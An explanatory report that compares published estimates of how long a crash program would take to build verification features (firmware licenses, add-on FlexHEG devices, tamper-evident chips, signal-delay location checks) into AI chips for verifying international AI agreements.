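# How fast could a crash program build verification features into AI chips?

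## What would a crash program build, and when is it finished?

AI chips are the specialized processors that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers to create and run AI systems. A verification feature is hardware or firmware, on or beside such a chip, that lets an outsider check a claim about where the chip is or how its owner uses it. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip's internal controllers, and the manufacturer normally signs it and can update it after sale. A crash program would try to produce these features much faster than ordinary product development by spending far more money and accepting far more risk. It might begin with something like the publicly backed research effort that Ammann and Dalrymple call for in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, modeled on DARPA, the US military's research agency.

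Demand for verification tools comes from distrust between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that a government that limits its AI development while a rival carries on may end up weaker. It may therefore refuse any limit it cannot see the other side keeping. Companies face the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools.

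Diplomats have so far produced promises on AI but no way to verify them. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions that involve AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

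Nuclear missiles are easier to inspect than computations. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, as described in the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*. A computation has no size or shape to check, and its data are often secret. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a human inspector sees and remembers things unrelated to the agreement, whereas both sides can read checking code in advance and confirm that it returns only the agreed answer.

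### One claim as an example

Suppose two governments agree that certain data centers may run existing AI models but may not train large new ones. Training creates a model, and inference uses a finished one, for instance to answer a question. The operator of a data center then has to prove a claim such as "this cluster ran only inference last month" or, more loosely, "no training run on this cluster exceeded a set number of operations". Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, lists almost the same claim among those that verification tools might support in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft international agreement with a rule of this kind.

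An earlier US rule gives a sense of the scale. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, 30,000 of these chips would need

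10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or about 96 days. The violation to catch is therefore a large and slow one, which helps the inspectors.

Baker and colleagues split the proof into two parts. The operator has to show that the declared work matched its declaration, and that no undeclared work took place on either known or hidden chips. A verification feature can help prove the first on a single cluster, but proving the second depends on how many of the world's chips have the feature.

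### Three places for the feature

The quickest place to add verification features is the firmware on chips that customers already own. Many chips have secure boot, meaning that they run only code signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer can send out an update that the owner cannot quietly replace. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe firmware that would stop a chip from working unless it periodically received a fresh license. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the license only after auditors had received evidence that the chip had followed the rule. In the running example, that evidence is a record with no large training run in it. The weakness is that such firmware relies on whatever physical security the chip had when it left the factory. Outsiders also find it hard to confirm what proprietary code on a proprietary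 chip does.

A manufacturer or a third party can instead add a device beside the chip. The simplest is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places its device where a data center's clusters connect to the outside world. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, also starts from network taps, and its inspectors would examine random samples of the recorded traffic on machines cut off from any network. To test the inference-only claim, they could rerun the declared model on the sampled inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. Secret training would leave traffic that the declared model cannot reproduce, or periods with too little output to account for the time.

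FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a more ambitious add-on. It is an auditable processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that checks whether an AI chip's work follows agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into a replacement for the network interface controller, which already handles the chip's traffic with other machines. They worry that with any retrofit, an owner may find a way to separate the device from the chip it monitors.

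The third possibility is to add new circuits to the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks among the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each block shuts off essential logic unless it has recently received authorization. To renew its authorization, the block generates a single-use random number, the chip's owner sends the number to an authorizer, and the authorizer uses a secret key to issue a license that works only for that number. Designers could put an operation counter in the same place. Signals that never leave the chip are very hard for an attacker to reach, but the design needs the chip company's full cooperation and does not cover chips already sold.

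### Why anyone would believe the chip

In all of these designs, the verifier reads a message from a machine that the other side owns. The message's credibility and every later security claim depend on the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks all other code. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains that the manufacturer embeds a signing key during production and that the root of trust checks the firmware each time the machine starts. The chip can then issue a remote attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the code it is running. Usually the verifier first sends a random number for the chip to include, so that the owner cannot replay an old statement, and then checks the signature against a list of genuine chips. An attestation by itself proves only which code is running, so the verifier needs that code's records to tell whether the cluster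 did inference or training.

An owner who extracts a chip's signing key can sign anything with it. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of an owner who defeats a location check by copying the key to a second chip, leaving the second chip where the regulator expects the first, and moving the first elsewhere. Designers of ordinary chip security have mostly tried to protect the owner from outsiders, but verification features have to resist tampering by the owner, who has the machine in their own building for years.

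Designers therefore need physical protection too. A tamper-evident device keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof device resists interference or disables itself without an inspector present, though real devices only approach that ideal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement, because breaking the enclosure destroys the chip's capability. Both kinds of protection are difficult to apply to AI chips because the enclosure must let heat out and very fast data connections through. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) singles out this difficulty.

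The kind of tamper protection a treaty needs depends partly on whether the claim being verified is about the past or the future. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for a claim like "this cluster ran only inference last month", since tampering with many devices could not go unnoticed. If the claim is "this cluster will run only inference next year", the device must be able to disable the chip before an attacker gets around the rule.

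### How hard will the owner try?

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report distinguishes three settings by how much an attacker will spend and how much the attacker minds being discovered. The right-hand column below matches those settings with the stages in which the report proposes introducing the technology. The examples are illustrations.

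| Setting | The attacker | Example under the inference-only rule | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery | A cloud company under its own country's law | Signed firmware on existing security hardware |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery | A state that cheats and wants the treaty to survive | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections |
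| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and does not mind discovery | A state that has decided to break the treaty | Hardware as close to tamper-proof as engineers can make it |

An agreement between the United States and China would sit in the middle row while both wanted to keep it, and would drop to the bottom row if either stopped caring. The engineering target for the middle row is lower than it may seem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that against states, a chip need only leave evidence of an attack for inspectors to find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency works with nuclear material. Physically altering thousands of chips one by one is also implausible, even for a very capable attacker. All this assumes that inspectors are allowed in. Harack thinks that confidential computing, the commercial security technology in Nvidia's recent chips,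 is probably enough to begin verification, but its designers did not have great powers in mind as attackers.

### From specification to data center

How much a crash program can hurry depends on how many of the following stages its feature must pass through.

1. Specification. The chip company decides what the chip must do, including which facts it must prove and against which attackers.
2. Logic design. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialized programming language.
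3. Checking. Engineers simulate the design and hunt for errors. The industry calls this step "verification", which has nothing to do with verifying treaties.
4. Physical layout. Engineers and their software turn the logic into a drawing of every transistor and wire.
5. Tape-out. The company sends the finished design to the factory. For nearly all advanced AI chips the factory belongs to TSMC, in Taiwan.
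6. Mask making. Specialists produce the mask set, the patterned plates that print each layer of the chip.
7. Wafer processing. The factory builds up the layers on discs of silicon called wafers. The time a wafer takes from entering the factory to leaving it is the cycle time.
8. Packaging with memory. Another plant mounts the cut-out chips next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.
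9. Testing. Engineers try out the first samples and, for a security feature, hired attackers try to break them. A serious flaw means a respin, a further manufacturing run of a corrected design.
10. Volume shipment. The factory repeats stages 7 to 9 for hundreds of thousands of chips.
11. Installation. Operators put the chips into servers and connect power, cooling and networks, often while older chips go on working nearby.

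New circuits have to pass through all eleven. Firmware for existing chips needs no manufacturing. An add-on device has its own life cycle, which can be much shorter if its designers use simple chips already on sale. Security also depends on who handles the chip before delivery. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may get access to it during packaging, testing and other steps.

### Four finish lines

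People who estimate how long such a program would take often mean different things by "done". A working prototype is a device that performs the check in a laboratory or on a test rack. Amodo is building one with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs another test installation, which a government-funded team attacks. First shipment comes when a customer receives a production unit with the feature. Volume shipment comes when suppliers deliver such units in the quantities of a normal chip generation. The last milestone, a majority of the installed base, comes when chips with the feature provide more than half of the computing power of all AI chips in use.

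The last line matters most for a treaty because a state can train on any chips the feature does not cover. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, including old chips. They estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Even if half of those chips had the feature, some 10 million would not, and the illustrative run of 10^26 operations needs 30,000. Governments would still have to inspect the chips without the feature, fit them with add-on devices or switch them off.

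The answer can change by years depending on what counts as finished. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new circuits to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips stopped being useful for frontier AI. (This is a different test from whether a majority of installed chips have the feature, but it serves for the arithmetic.) Suppose a program demonstrates a prototype after one year and takes four years to add the feature to all leading designs. Older chips would then drop out of frontier work 6.7 to 7.9 years after the start. The engineers could truthfully call this a one-year effort, but a treaty negotiator, who has to worry about what a rival's older chips are doing in the meantime, would count the full 6.7 to 7.9 years.

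## How long do published studies say it would take?

Published estimates run from a few weeks to about eight years, largely because they measure the time to different endpoints. There are also few of them. A small group of researchers published these estimates between 2024 and 2026, often in a sentence or two of a much longer report. In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed lead time among the topics needing further investigation.

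To use any of these figures, a planner needs to know when the estimated period starts, what marks its end, who does the work, and how hard the chip's owner will try to defeat the verification features.

### Security built into the chip

Later writers rely most on a January 2024 estimate from CNAS that leading chip companies could reach adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of involved technical effort. CNAS thought that AI chips already had some of the parts its design needed and that moderate development would probably fill the gaps. The estimate is for the hard part, making the chips tamper-evident and tamper-proof. It runs from when the companies put engineers on the problem until they solve it, so getting the chips into data centers takes extra time.

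CNAS also estimates, more loosely, that developing and deploying its mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. A timeline of months makes sense for firmware, which CNAS proposed sending to exported chips as a first step, before any company had made the underlying hardware more secure.

The CNAS report gives a range of 18 months to 4 years, but some readers have taken a longer figure from it, 4 to 8 years for full tamper-proofing. Both ranges could be right. The most sensible reading is that the shorter range is for a tamper-evident chip that inspectors can check, while the longer one is nearer the time for a chip that needs no inspectors. CNAS leaves full tamper-proofing to later generations of chips, so a range that begins at 18 months can hardly include it. Tamper-evident chips may still be adequate against a covert attacker. The two ranges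 are easy to confuse because the report mentions tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing together just before it gives the shorter one.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years for new circuits starts from the day a manufacturer begins active work. As their only stated support for this rough estimate, they write in a footnote that Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but that "some sources" put a major change of architecture at three years from design to rollout. Three years is within the range, but one year is harder to explain, since they also write that such changes probably need years of preparation for each type of chip, partly because manufacturing cycles last years. The low end makes most sense for a small change to designs already well advanced, and every leading chip company would have to make that change at about the same time.

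In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest three to five years for security built directly into AI chips. Even just to report a chip's location reliably, they think a new chip with better protection for its secret key would probably add at least two years. That includes extensive testing and time for each side to become confident that the other has not planted a backdoor.

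Much of Scher and Thiergart's caution probably comes from the attackers they consider, which are the most capable states, with the chips in their own buildings and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on defeating the mechanism. They want verification and enforcement to make violations enormously harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. By that standard, the 96-day run in the earlier example would take over 26 years.

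### Devices added to chips already in use

Scher and Thiergart expect an add-on device to be ready sooner. They estimate perhaps one to two years to develop a FlexHEG that reports the chip's location, and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. The device's processor can be much slower than an AI chip, so it is simpler to secure and factories can make it quickly in large numbers.

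Checking whether a cluster ran only inference last month requires a device that observes the chip's work, because a location report doesn't show what the chip computed. Scher and Thiergart estimate a wider range of two to five years, including installation, for their main FlexHEG design, but they think engineers could design and test one particular version in under two years and then retrofit it.

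The one-year estimate for mass production and fitting may already be out of date. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips worldwide in the low millions. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million, though they may define the category differently. Fitting devices to that many chips in a year would mean about 55,000 chips a day, or nearly 7,000 servers a day if one enclosure covered a server with eight chips. Someone would also have to find the chips first, and Scher and Thiergart expect to rely partly on owners' reports, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

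Petrie and Aarne approach the same problem from the bottom up. Near the end of their report is a roadmap for an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million, which would build a working FlexHEG without depending on the chip companies. It has four projects, each with an estimate of the labor:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure, adapted from existing methods | 2–10 |
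| Processor that both sides can audit, including a study of existing options | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of the computations the chip performs | about 24 |
| Software that checks this record against the agreed rules | 14 or more |

The total is roughly 52 to 92 person-years. If the system is easy to integrate with current hardware, Petrie and Aarne think deployment could follow within two to four years, through either a firmware update or a retrofitted device. Over that time, the four projects would occupy something like 13 to 46 people, so a shortage of engineers is unlikely to lengthen the schedule. Petrie and Aarne are most uncertain about whether the pieces will work with modern chips and large AI workloads at short notice. They want to know, for example, how often technicians must open the machines for maintenance, because any legitimate repair could be used to disguise tampering. If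 integration is hard, deployment has to wait until chip designers include the system in new products.

The roadmap's estimate of two to four years also leaves out some work. It calls for tests by hired attackers within the individual projects, "ideally" or "if possible", but leaves security testing of the complete system to follow-up work. It also aims for tamper evidence, so a treaty negotiator who needs an enclosure that could hold out against an openly hostile state cannot use the estimate. That enclosure would be a separate project, which governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge.

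The same report sets large-scale deployment by 2027 as a target, not a forecast. Petrie and Aarne chose the date because companies planned to build enormous data centers from 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still run on that hardware. A two-to-four-year project that began when the report came out in April 2025 would finish between April 2027 and April 2029. If it began in December 2026, it would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, after much of the planned construction.

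The shortest figure is also a target. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, requires a deployment time of "weeks or months, not years". It proposes network taps and random checks in which the outside verifier receives only signed digital fingerprints of the traffic. To make that timeline possible, it rules out unproven technology and relies mostly on commodity equipment with existing supply chains.

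Even if the equipment meets this requirement, the time estimate covers only deployment. The author is still asking readers to find faults in the design on paper, before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Testers then have to learn what ordinary malfunctions look like, so that governments can tell a flipped bit from a treaty violation. The draft doesn't estimate how long any of this would take. It also leaves out the procedure for secure installation and the search for hidden data centers.

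### Measures that need less engineering

Scher and Thiergart rate dozens of other measures, many of which need no change to the chip. In the selection below, the estimates lengthen quickly as measures depend more on secure hardware. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The times cover design and implementation.

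| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips in a data center | High | under 1 year |
| Slow network links between small groups of chips | High | under 1 year |
| Comparison of power use and traffic with approved workloads | High | under 2 years |
| Sensors on chips for power use and traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Operating licenses delivered through firmware | Medium | 1–3 years |
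| Location checks based on signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
| Rerunning samples of declared work in a trusted data center | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Main FlexHEG design | Medium | 2–5 years |

Slow network links could help enforce the inference-only rule. The operator would divide a cluster into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer users' questions in text, which takes little traffic. Large training runs usually spread their work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange large updates to the model, and the slow links would severely delay that exchange. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the wiring without seeing anyone's code. The idea extends a 2024 RAND proposal for new chips, but it would need only existing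 equipment. It could fail if researchers learn to train across slow connections, and it may also block permitted work such as generating video.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that making firmware licenses work would take one to three years, but they think the licenses would be very unlikely to resist a state without additional protection such as security cameras. The times in the last column therefore don't show how much a rival government could trust a feature.

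### Until chips without the feature stop mattering

The longest estimates include the time it takes new chips to displace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, including 2.7 to 3.9 years for displacement, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, older chips would drop out of frontier AI between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

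*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in April 2026, gives 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Ansari attributes both figures to the CNAS report. This total includes deployment, while the estimate of 4 to 8 years for full tamper-proofing covers only development. If full tamper-proofing takes that long and deployment takes another 4 years, a treaty that depends on tamper-proof chips would be 8 to 12 years away.

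Ansari also worries about the delay because hardware rules are practical only while a few companies and countries control the production of advanced chips, and that control may end by the time the mechanisms are developed and deployed. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Ansari puts on-chip counting of operations in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. By the time such a counter is widespread, new chip factories outside the agreement could be making chips without one.

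### The estimates side by side

Times in the table are in years unless marked otherwise. The total for Ansari is the sum of the paper's two periods.

| Estimate | Count starts | Count ends | Time | Effort and attacker assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, hardened chips | Leading firms begin work | Adequate hardware security | 1.5–4 | Involved effort by leading firms; adequacy depends on the attacker | Its own judgment |
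| Petrie and Aarne, new circuits | Manufacturer begins active work | All leading designs changed | 1–4 | Ordinary product development | Rough estimate; unnamed sources on Nvidia |
| Scher and Thiergart, security in the chip | Start of development | Chips with the necessary security | 3–5 | Exceptional political will; most capable states | Their own judgment, literature and experts |
| Scher and Thiergart, add-on for location | Start of development | Devices fitted to existing chips | 2–3 | Same | Same |
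| Scher and Thiergart, main FlexHEG design | Start of development | Design in use | 2–5 | Same | Same, with earlier FlexHEG work |
| Petrie and Aarne, retrofit or firmware | Start of an outside project | Deployment, if integration is easy | 2–4 | $10–100 million; covert attacker | List of projects with labor estimates |
| *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, network taps | Decision to deploy | System in place | Weeks or months | Existing supply chains; covert state attacker | A requirement, not a forecast |
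| Petrie and Aarne, new circuits and displacement | Manufacturer begins active work | Older chips no longer useful for frontier AI | 3.7–7.9 | Ordinary product development | Their 1–4 years plus Epoch AI's figure |
| Ansari, development and deployment | Leading firms begin work | Sufficiently widespread deployment | 5.5–8 | Same as CNAS | CNAS |

### Who relies on whom

The nine rows come from five publications whose writers drew on one another's work, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report with two colleagues and the FlexHEG report with James Petrie. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report and earlier FlexHEG work by Petrie and others when discussing the mechanisms, and they thank Petrie and one of Aarne's CNAS co-authors for discussion or feedback. Ansari takes the development and deployment times from CNAS. The draft on network taps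 also acknowledges Scher's comments on its first version.

This is normal in a young field, and people who know the subject should read each other's drafts. But it means that Ansari's 2026 paper does not independently confirm the 2024 figure, even though it is more than two years newer. The agreement between CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years and Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years is also weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates came from people who didn't know each other.

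The most helpful evidence would be a schedule from an AI chip designer that breaks work on the security feature into the ordinary stages of design, manufacture and testing. Petrie and Aarne had only secondhand information about how long Nvidia takes. Their list of projects is more useful, because a skeptic can at least dispute the number of person-years it gives for an enclosure. But the list covers the add-on, and it gives little indication of how long the chip companies would take to build the same thing into their products.

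### How much urgency do they assume?

Only Scher and Thiergart assume something close to a crash program. They imagine political will like that of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but worldwide. They suppose that governments could then easily find the thousands of people that many of the measures would require. They call these assumptions very optimistic and their estimates quick and preliminary, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

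CNAS assumes that leading companies work hard on the problem, but the main incentive it proposes is commercial. The US government would promise chip companies better access to export markets if they built in particular security features. This would require no public money, though CNAS also wants the government to fund some research outside the companies, for instance on enclosures. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for new circuits relies on what they could learn about Nvidia's usual pace. Their outside project has a budget of $100 million, which is modest for a national emergency, and they think help from chip designers could speed up the work dramatically.

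Scher and Thiergart assume the most urgency but give the longest time for security inside the chip, three to five years compared with Petrie and Aarne's one to four. They also assume the most dangerous attackers and include the time rivals need to trust the result, which probably add more time than governments save by hurrying. Comparing the urgent estimates with the ordinary ones therefore doesn't show how much time urgency saves. None of these figures can simply be halved on the grounds that a crash program would be faster, and halving Scher and Thiergart's would count the urgency twice because their estimate already assumes it.

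### Where the estimators really disagree

Published estimates range from one to eight years, mostly because they measure the time to different milestones. Installing an add-on that can monitor a chip's work would take two to four years in one report and two to five in another. Building new security into the chip itself would take one to five years across three reports. Displacing older chips, the last stage of deployment, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in one estimate and 5.5 to 8 in another.

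The estimates still differ on some points, including how soon a secure new chip could be ready. Petrie and Aarne's low estimate is one year, and Scher and Thiergart's is three. The stronger attacker explains some of the gap, but the one-year figure is the least well supported in the table. Three years is a safer minimum for a substantial change, since it also agrees with the secondhand account of Nvidia's schedule.

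The studies also differ over how much harder a tamper-proof chip is to build than a tamper-evident one. CNAS puts the tamper-proof chip in a later stage. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for either, although they rate the tamper-proof version less feasible. CNAS's order is more plausible because stopping an attack is harder than recording one, and Scher and Thiergart's estimate is weak evidence against it because the range is wide and they have low confidence in it.

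The deepest dispute is about whether rival states could ever trust the same chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that research should give this goal very low priority. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing the impurities in the silicon, which leaves no extra components or layout changes for an inspector to see. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust and, according to the draft, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. If that record is a guide, a mutually trusted AI chip might not exist after five or even ten years.

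The FlexHEG designers were more hopeful. They were confident in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* that some version was technically feasible, but left open whether it could be secure enough without hurting the price and performance of the whole package too much. To guard against sabotage, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of a small checking processor, scanning randomly chosen samples, and perhaps having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each result. The draft on network taps also relies on redundancy, but each government supplies a device it trusts, and neither has to trust the other's. This second approach has a clear advantage for a crash program because it doesn't depend on first finding a way to prove that a chip hasn't been sabotaged.

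Part of this choice is political. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses on-chip and off-chip mechanisms, and how certain the verifier needs to be, as political options and trade-offs. A government that admits inspectors and guards can use equipment that is ready sooner, while one that refuses them needs chips that resist tampering on their own, which have the longest estimates in the table.

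People drafting a treaty for the near future have tended to rely on giving inspectors access to chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move the vast majority of AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors can monitor them or confirm that they are switched off. The drafters acknowledge in their notes that better hardware might one day make this unnecessary. Because current chips have limited security, they see destroying existing chips as the only other feasible option.

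## What could be done with security hardware already on the chips?

Firmware updates could add verification features to millions of chips already in use, but only by repurposing their existing security hardware. When a chip is still being designed, its designers can also save time by including a security block that someone else has finished.

### What a current chip carries

Nvidia's data-center chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Recent generations are Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Secure boot alone wouldn't stop the owner of such a chip from reinstalling last year's firmware, which also has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this. As Petrie and Aarne explain, the chip stores a number in secure memory and rejects any firmware whose version number isn't higher.

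Confidential computing uses the chip's secret key. It lets customers run code on a machine that someone else operates, keeps the operator from reading or altering their data, and gives them signed proof that the protection is on.

New verification code would also need a processor to run on. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processor cores on each GPU. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne find processors like these especially promising because they can monitor the chip's work directly.

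Secure boot also determines who can issue the update. The chip will not run verification code written by a government's engineers unless the chip designer has signed it. A crash program that relies on firmware therefore needs the designer's help from the start, whether by contract or by law. It may be possible to avoid relying on the main designer, since other companies make some of the components that sit beside the AI chip and could update those instead.

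### A location check

The simplest thing to build is a location check based on signal delay. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about this method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. With new firmware it could work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
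2. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it immediately.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. Servers in other places do the same, which narrows down where the chip can be.

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by copying the key to another machine. The firmware has to sign quickly, because every millisecond it spends on the signature adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

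Chips already sign random numbers when they perform remote attestation, so most of what this kind of check needs exists. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, described such a check in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), a podcast episode about the bill that became the Chip Security Act.

CSET compared signal delay with physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. Only signal delay and physical inspections met all four of its criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). In simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has serious limitations. The study was also about smugglers, whereas a state that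 wants to hide a cluster can keep its chips off the public network, where they will not respond to the signals.

### A license that runs out

An operating license deals with silent chips, because a chip that receives no license stops working. A processor already on the chip could enforce the rule, in three steps:

1. The designer writes firmware that stops or slows the chip when its license expires, and signs it.
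2. The owner installs the firmware. Attestation shows inspectors which version each chip is running, and rollback protection prevents a return to the old one.
3. Before each license expires, the owner sends the licensing authority the evidence that the agreement requires. If the evidence is satisfactory, the authority issues a new license through the same exchange as in the proposal for embedded off-switches.

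The second step is the weakest, because an owner can skip the update and keep using the chip normally without a license. Somebody has to find each chip and update it once, with the owner's consent or an inspector watching. A license that expires by date also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for a full FlexHEG system.

Licensing also gives a lot of power to whoever issues the licenses. If an American authority licensed Chinese chips, it could shut down much of China's AI industry over an unrelated dispute, so China would probably not agree. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the owner's own side issues the licenses, using a small number of chips known to the other side. The other side monitors all communication with those chips, so it learns of every license but can't refuse one. Sabotage of the licensing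 chips would cut off new licenses, so the owner could keep spares in a highly secure place.

This milder version would suit a treaty between rivals better, at least at first. It gives up automatic enforcement, but a government would still get the information it needs, because it would see when licenses go to chips it didn't know about.

### A signed record of the work

To confirm that a cluster ran only inference last month, the inspectors need a record of the work itself.

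Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were approaching the problem in 2025. When a job starts, keys in the server's main processor and its GPU sign a list of the loaded software and a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data that the operator loads later. An auditor who receives the complete logs can check the signatures and see which program ran on which data. In the running example, the logs should show finished models answering questions and no program that changes a model.

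At first, human auditors would read these logs, which would expose a company's secrets to them. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to automate the reading. Developers could build models through an approved interface that blocks forbidden jobs. Software could scan ordinary code and usage data for signs of forbidden jobs. Or the developer could state exactly why a job complies, and the software would check only that claim. The auditor would see only a signed certificate for each job that passes.

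A harder problem is that a genuine record may be incomplete. With today's confidential computing, an operator could record the inference and then run a training job with the recording switched off. Baker and colleagues think secure boot may be able to prevent this if it is permanently on and accepts only firmware that records everything. The operator could then neither delete a certificate nor avoid creating one. They also warn that it remains difficult to identify models and data that the operator has deliberately disguised.

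An imperfect record can still be useful. If the operator of the 30,000-chip cluster in the running example could hide only a tenth of its computing time, the 96-day training run would take about 960 days to complete in secret. But an operator with ten such clusters could, in theory, finish in 96 days by using the hidden tenth of each, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps in the records across all of an operator's sites.

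In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing was in early access and covered only a single server, according to Petrie and Aarne, whereas a large training run uses thousands. Covering a large run would require combining signed records from individual servers and protecting the traffic between them.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best evidence of how fast this kind of work can go. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install to monitor the health of their GPUs. Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release in May 2026. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software went from announcement to release in about five months, and Nvidia announced the requirement within a year.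 Nvidia had started development before the first announcement, so the whole job took longer.

The system checks a chip's identity through ordinary attestation, as Nvidia explains on its developer site. A small program on each server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates stored on the device. The program sends the result to an Nvidia service, which compares it with reference values Nvidia generated when it built the firmware. The service returns a pass or fail result every day or on request. For location, the system relies on data from the servers and on communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

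This is much faster than Scher and Thiergart's two to four years for location checks based on signal delay, but their estimate assumed that states would attack the mechanism. Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool for willing customers, and its program runs on a server the customer controls. The attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, so the H100s in the running example would get monitoring without the signed proof. Nvidia also decides what passes, so Chinese inspectors would have to accept an American company's word for every pass.

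Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it also cannot stop a chip. In announcing the service, Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. By Nvidia's count, the service covers over 100,000 GPUs so far, about 0.5% of Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

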